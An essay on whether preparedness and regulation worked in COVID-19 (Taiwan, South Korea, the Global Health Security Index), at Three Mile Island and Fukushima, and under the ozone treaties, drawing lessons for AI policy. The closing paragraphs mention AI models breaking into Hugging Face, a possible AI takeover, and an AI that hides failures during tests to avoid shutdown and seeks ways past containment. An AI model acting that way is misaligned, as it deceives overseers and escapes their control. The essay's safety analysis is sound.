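In the first checks, the Global Health Security Index was a poor predictor of how well countries handled the coronavirus pandemic. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 mostly rich countries by their cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to mid-May 2020. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th. New Zealand, only 35th in the world on the index, did best. Another early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint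 External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths.

These results relied on poor data. In Abbey and colleagues' figures, fewer than 1% of British patients had recovered, compared with 124% of New Zealand's, so the ranking partly reflected how well countries kept records. The results also depended on the date. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared major EU countries and Britain at several points in the pandemic. Early on, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was 0.52, so better-prepared countries tended to do worse. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

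Two other problems made well-prepared countries look bad. Countries with weak health systems fail to record many Covid-19 deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who are far more likely to die of the disease. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) corrected for both in 183 countries. It accounted for unrecorded deaths by using estimates of excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the normal number. To adjust for age, it divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate for that group.

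For example, suppose two countries each had 10,000 excess deaths. If American rates predict 20,000 deaths in the older country and 5,000 in the younger one, their ratios of actual to predicted deaths are 0.5 and 2, so the older country did much better. This adjustment changed the correlation with the index from 0.11 to −0.39, meaning that higher scores went with fewer deaths, but the scores accounted for only about 15% of the variation between countries.

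The link remained when Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income, but it did not appear when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or the *Economist*. Some of them worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributed the early results largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* also found that the link with death rates turned from slightly positive to negative after corrections for undercounting and age, though the margin of error just reached zero.

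It is harder to tell whether preparation saved lives or well-run countries had both better scores and fewer deaths. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries and found the expected link between better scores and fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years they could not distinguish it from chance. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparation was useless.

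The individual parts of the index are more informative. The table gives some of the correlations Ledesma and colleagues found between these parts and age-adjusted excess deaths.

| What the index scored | Correlation with deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Practising the plans | −0.12 |
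| Trained epidemiologists | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The last three are too small to distinguish from zero. This counts against the idea that a specialist agency makes the difference, although the index relied on public information and could not easily measure the quality of a country's drills or epidemiologists. The strongest results are for things a country needs every day. General competence may be the best preparation, in which case an AI agency in a badly run government would not achieve much.

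Politicians can also override a capable agency. In 2020, President Trump repeatedly contradicted his health officials. The United States had ranked first in four of the index's six categories, but 19th for its wider political and social conditions.

### What Taiwan and South Korea had ready

Taiwan's national health insurance database is the clearest example of an everyday institution that helped during COVID-19. Doctors had to send their claims to it within 24 hours. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, some infected people had hidden their travel history to avoid quarantine, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*. In early 2020, officials added immigration records to the database so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been in China.

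*Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) describes how officials then searched the database, which was part of a system for paying medical bills, for cases they had missed. They looked for people who had serious respiratory illness but had tested negative for flu. The search produced 113 suspected patients, one of whom had Covid-19. Investigators tested that patient's contacts and found three infected relatives.

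Taiwan had prepared the rest of its response specifically for epidemics. After SARS it had a national command centre, thermometers at its airports and officials with the legal power to quarantine people. Officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, the day China reported the outbreak. By the end of November 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths.

This success ended in May 2021, when the virus spread from a quarantine hotel. Total infections rose from 1,290 to almost 15,000 by the end of June. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*, blame loose isolation rules, too little testing and a lack of vaccinations. More than a year with hardly any cases may have made these precautions seem less urgent.

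South Korea learned from MERS, a coronavirus disease like COVID-19. In 2015 a businessman who had caught it in the Middle East visited several hospitals before anyone recognised his illness. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) reports that the government afterwards gained more disease investigators, an emergency operations centre and the power to publish where patients had been.

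A new procedure also allowed officials to approve emergency test kits in as little as one or two weeks instead of several months, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*. Private companies had also learned from MERS, and they soon enabled the country to test more than 20,000 people a day. But *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods* notes that health officials could also collect citizens' private data without their consent or a court's approval.

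The United States had an emergency approval procedure too, and both countries used theirs to authorise a Covid-19 test on February 4, 2020. South Korea then tested people on a huge scale while the United States fell behind. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) traces the difference to the events behind each law. Congress created the American procedure after the 2001 anthrax letters, mainly so that officials could hand out drugs and vaccines quickly after an attack. South Korea wanted to find infected people before they reached another hospital, so its procedure covered medical devices such as test kits but not new vaccines.

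The positions reversed when vaccines arrived, with the United States authorising them promptly and South Korea much more slowly. Kim's explanation leaves out some causes, such as a fault in the first American test kits. But it shows how a law that works well in the kind of emergency lawmakers remember can work badly in a slightly different one.

Countries did not need experience of SARS or MERS to succeed early, even if it helped Taiwan and South Korea to act sooner. SARS had barely touched New Zealand, yet Abbey and colleagues ranked it above every other country. As an island country, like Taiwan, New Zealand could also close its borders more easily than most.

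### Nuclear power before and after its accidents

Regulators licensed and inspected nuclear plants and required them to report incidents long before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A valve opened to relieve pressure in a reactor and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam, but the control room's instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

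Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake 18 months earlier without causing a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a description of that incident but classified it as a valve malfunction and did not mention that the operators had interrupted the cooling. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that one NRC inspector had seen the danger but, like the engineers who warned about the Challenger's seals, could not get managers to act. After about five months, the inspector went directly to two of the NRC's commissioners and met with them one week before the accident.

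The reporting system had delivered the information to the regulator, the NRC. But the NRC had no systematic way to review the reports, so it relied on individuals to remember incidents and notice patterns. Companies also had a financial reason not to look too hard for problems that might lead to stricter rules.

Licensing had a different weakness. Companies had to analyse what would happen if one component failed, but not if two failed independently. The valve that stuck did not count as safety equipment because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second did not count because the first was in front of it. The President's Commission concluded that companies had come to treat compliance with the rules as proof of safety.

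Yet the ordinary requirement that reactors have a strong containment building probably prevented a much worse outcome. Engineers had designed the building mainly for a large pipe break, but it kept in most of the radioactive material from a kind of accident that companies did not have to analyse. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

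The accident also led to many of today's nuclear safety practices. Plants had to notify the NRC immediately of significant events and hold regular emergency drills. The industry set up its own body to monitor safety. The NRC expanded an existing inspection programme, and at least two government inspectors now work full-time at each plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that significant events at American reactors have been close to zero for more than 25 years. The NRC is assessing its own work, but no American commercial reactor has melted down since the accident.

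Other countries learned from Three Mile Island too. NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes* reports that France, for example, wrote instructions for accidents worse than its plants were designed to withstand, and that international safety review teams started work in 1982. But these lessons did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power, and the reactors shut down automatically. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The owner, TEPCO, had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of less than six metres. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but managers treated this as hypothetical and asked for more study. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator four days before the disaster.

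That regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. An investigation for Japan's parliament later concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC had told American plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosions, partly by keeping portable equipment. Japanese officials knew about this but did not require the same of Japanese plants, although portable pumps and power supplies would also have been useful after a tsunami.

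Some preparation did help at Fukushima. After an earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant in 2007, the company built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima and stationed fire engines there. The centre opened in July 2010, eight months before the disaster. Staff managed the crisis from it and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. They would probably have had neither the centre nor the fire engines without the smaller accident in 2007.

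### A weak treaty on the ozone layer

Governments had no international regulator for the ozone layer when they adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The treaty committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring and to share information. It set no limits on CFCs because governments could not agree on any, and they decided to keep negotiating.

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. They could detect the decline because they had routinely measured ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors because they were far outside the expected range.

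In September 1987, two and a half years after the Vienna Convention, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which did limit CFCs. The convention had given them a procedure for adding such an agreement. Their negotiators already knew one another and could use a shared scientific assessment. The convention probably saved time, but it was not the only cause of the agreement. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public, even though scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible. DuPont, the largest producer, also dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986.

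The climate convention of 1992 also began with general promises and left most of the detail to later agreements, but global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. A weak treaty can lead to a strong one, but it doesn't necessarily do so. CFCs had few producers, and replacing them was affordable. AI also has few leading developers, but its customers are unlikely to give it up as easily.

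Monitoring remained useful after the protocol took effect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Governments could detect the violation because anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air, whereas an AI developer can hide an unsafe model on its own computers.

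### Laws that wait for a disaster

Many safety laws were passed soon after disasters. The American emergency drug law followed the anthrax letters, and Congress broadened it after Hurricane Katrina and again after the 2009 flu pandemic. Kim cites the biodefence expert Richard Danzig, who calls this pattern "punctuated evolution", in which policy changes only when a shock forces leaders to act. Taiwan passed its first general disaster law in 2000, the year after an earthquake killed more than 2,400 people. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring companies to show that drugs were safe before selling them.

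Rules sometimes come before most of the harm. Geneticists agreed in 1975 on safeguards for combining DNA from different organisms, before any known accident, and the US government adopted rules the next year. The Montreal Protocol came after visible damage to the ozone layer, but before most of the skin cancers it was meant to prevent. People may also notice laws that follow disasters more than laws that prevent them, because disasters that never happen get little attention.

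Even so, governments often learn by waiting for a disaster, which works only if people survive to change the law. Suppose regulators halve the risk in an industry after each accident. After three accidents, the risk would be an eighth of its original level. But if the first accident kills everyone, the later improvements never happen, and only precautions taken beforehand could have helped.

Institutions may be able to learn from near misses instead of disasters. The near miss at Davis-Besse gave the NRC most of what it needed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. California's plan to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face shows that legislators can respond to a near miss involving AI too. They may get many such warnings if AI causes harm gradually, but a sudden takeover might give them very few. The nuclear record also suggests that collecting reports helps only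 if someone compares the reports and has the authority to act on them.

These cases can't provide a reliable success rate for AI regulation. They cover only three fields, and people remember them because something went spectacularly wrong or unusually well. None of the disasters came close to ending humanity. Covid-19 caused roughly 15 to 18 million excess deaths in its first two years, but hospitals, courts and governments continued to work. Japan could call on foreign engineers after Fukushima, but an existential catastrophe might leave nobody outside it to help.

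None of the three dangers acted with a purpose, either. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but it can't read a government's pandemic plan. The faulty valve at Three Mile Island could not deliberately deceive inspectors, and the evidence from Davis-Besse stayed in the files for anyone to find. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown might behave well during tests and conceal its failures, so officials could lose their best source of warnings just as the danger grew.

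Precautions that don't depend on predicting a particular failure are therefore the most promising to borrow. The containment building limited the damage at Three Mile Island even though engineers had designed it for a different accident. Similar precautions for AI might include restricting which computers a model can reach and making sure power stations can run without it. They would be less reliable than concrete around a reactor, because a capable AI system could look for a way past them.
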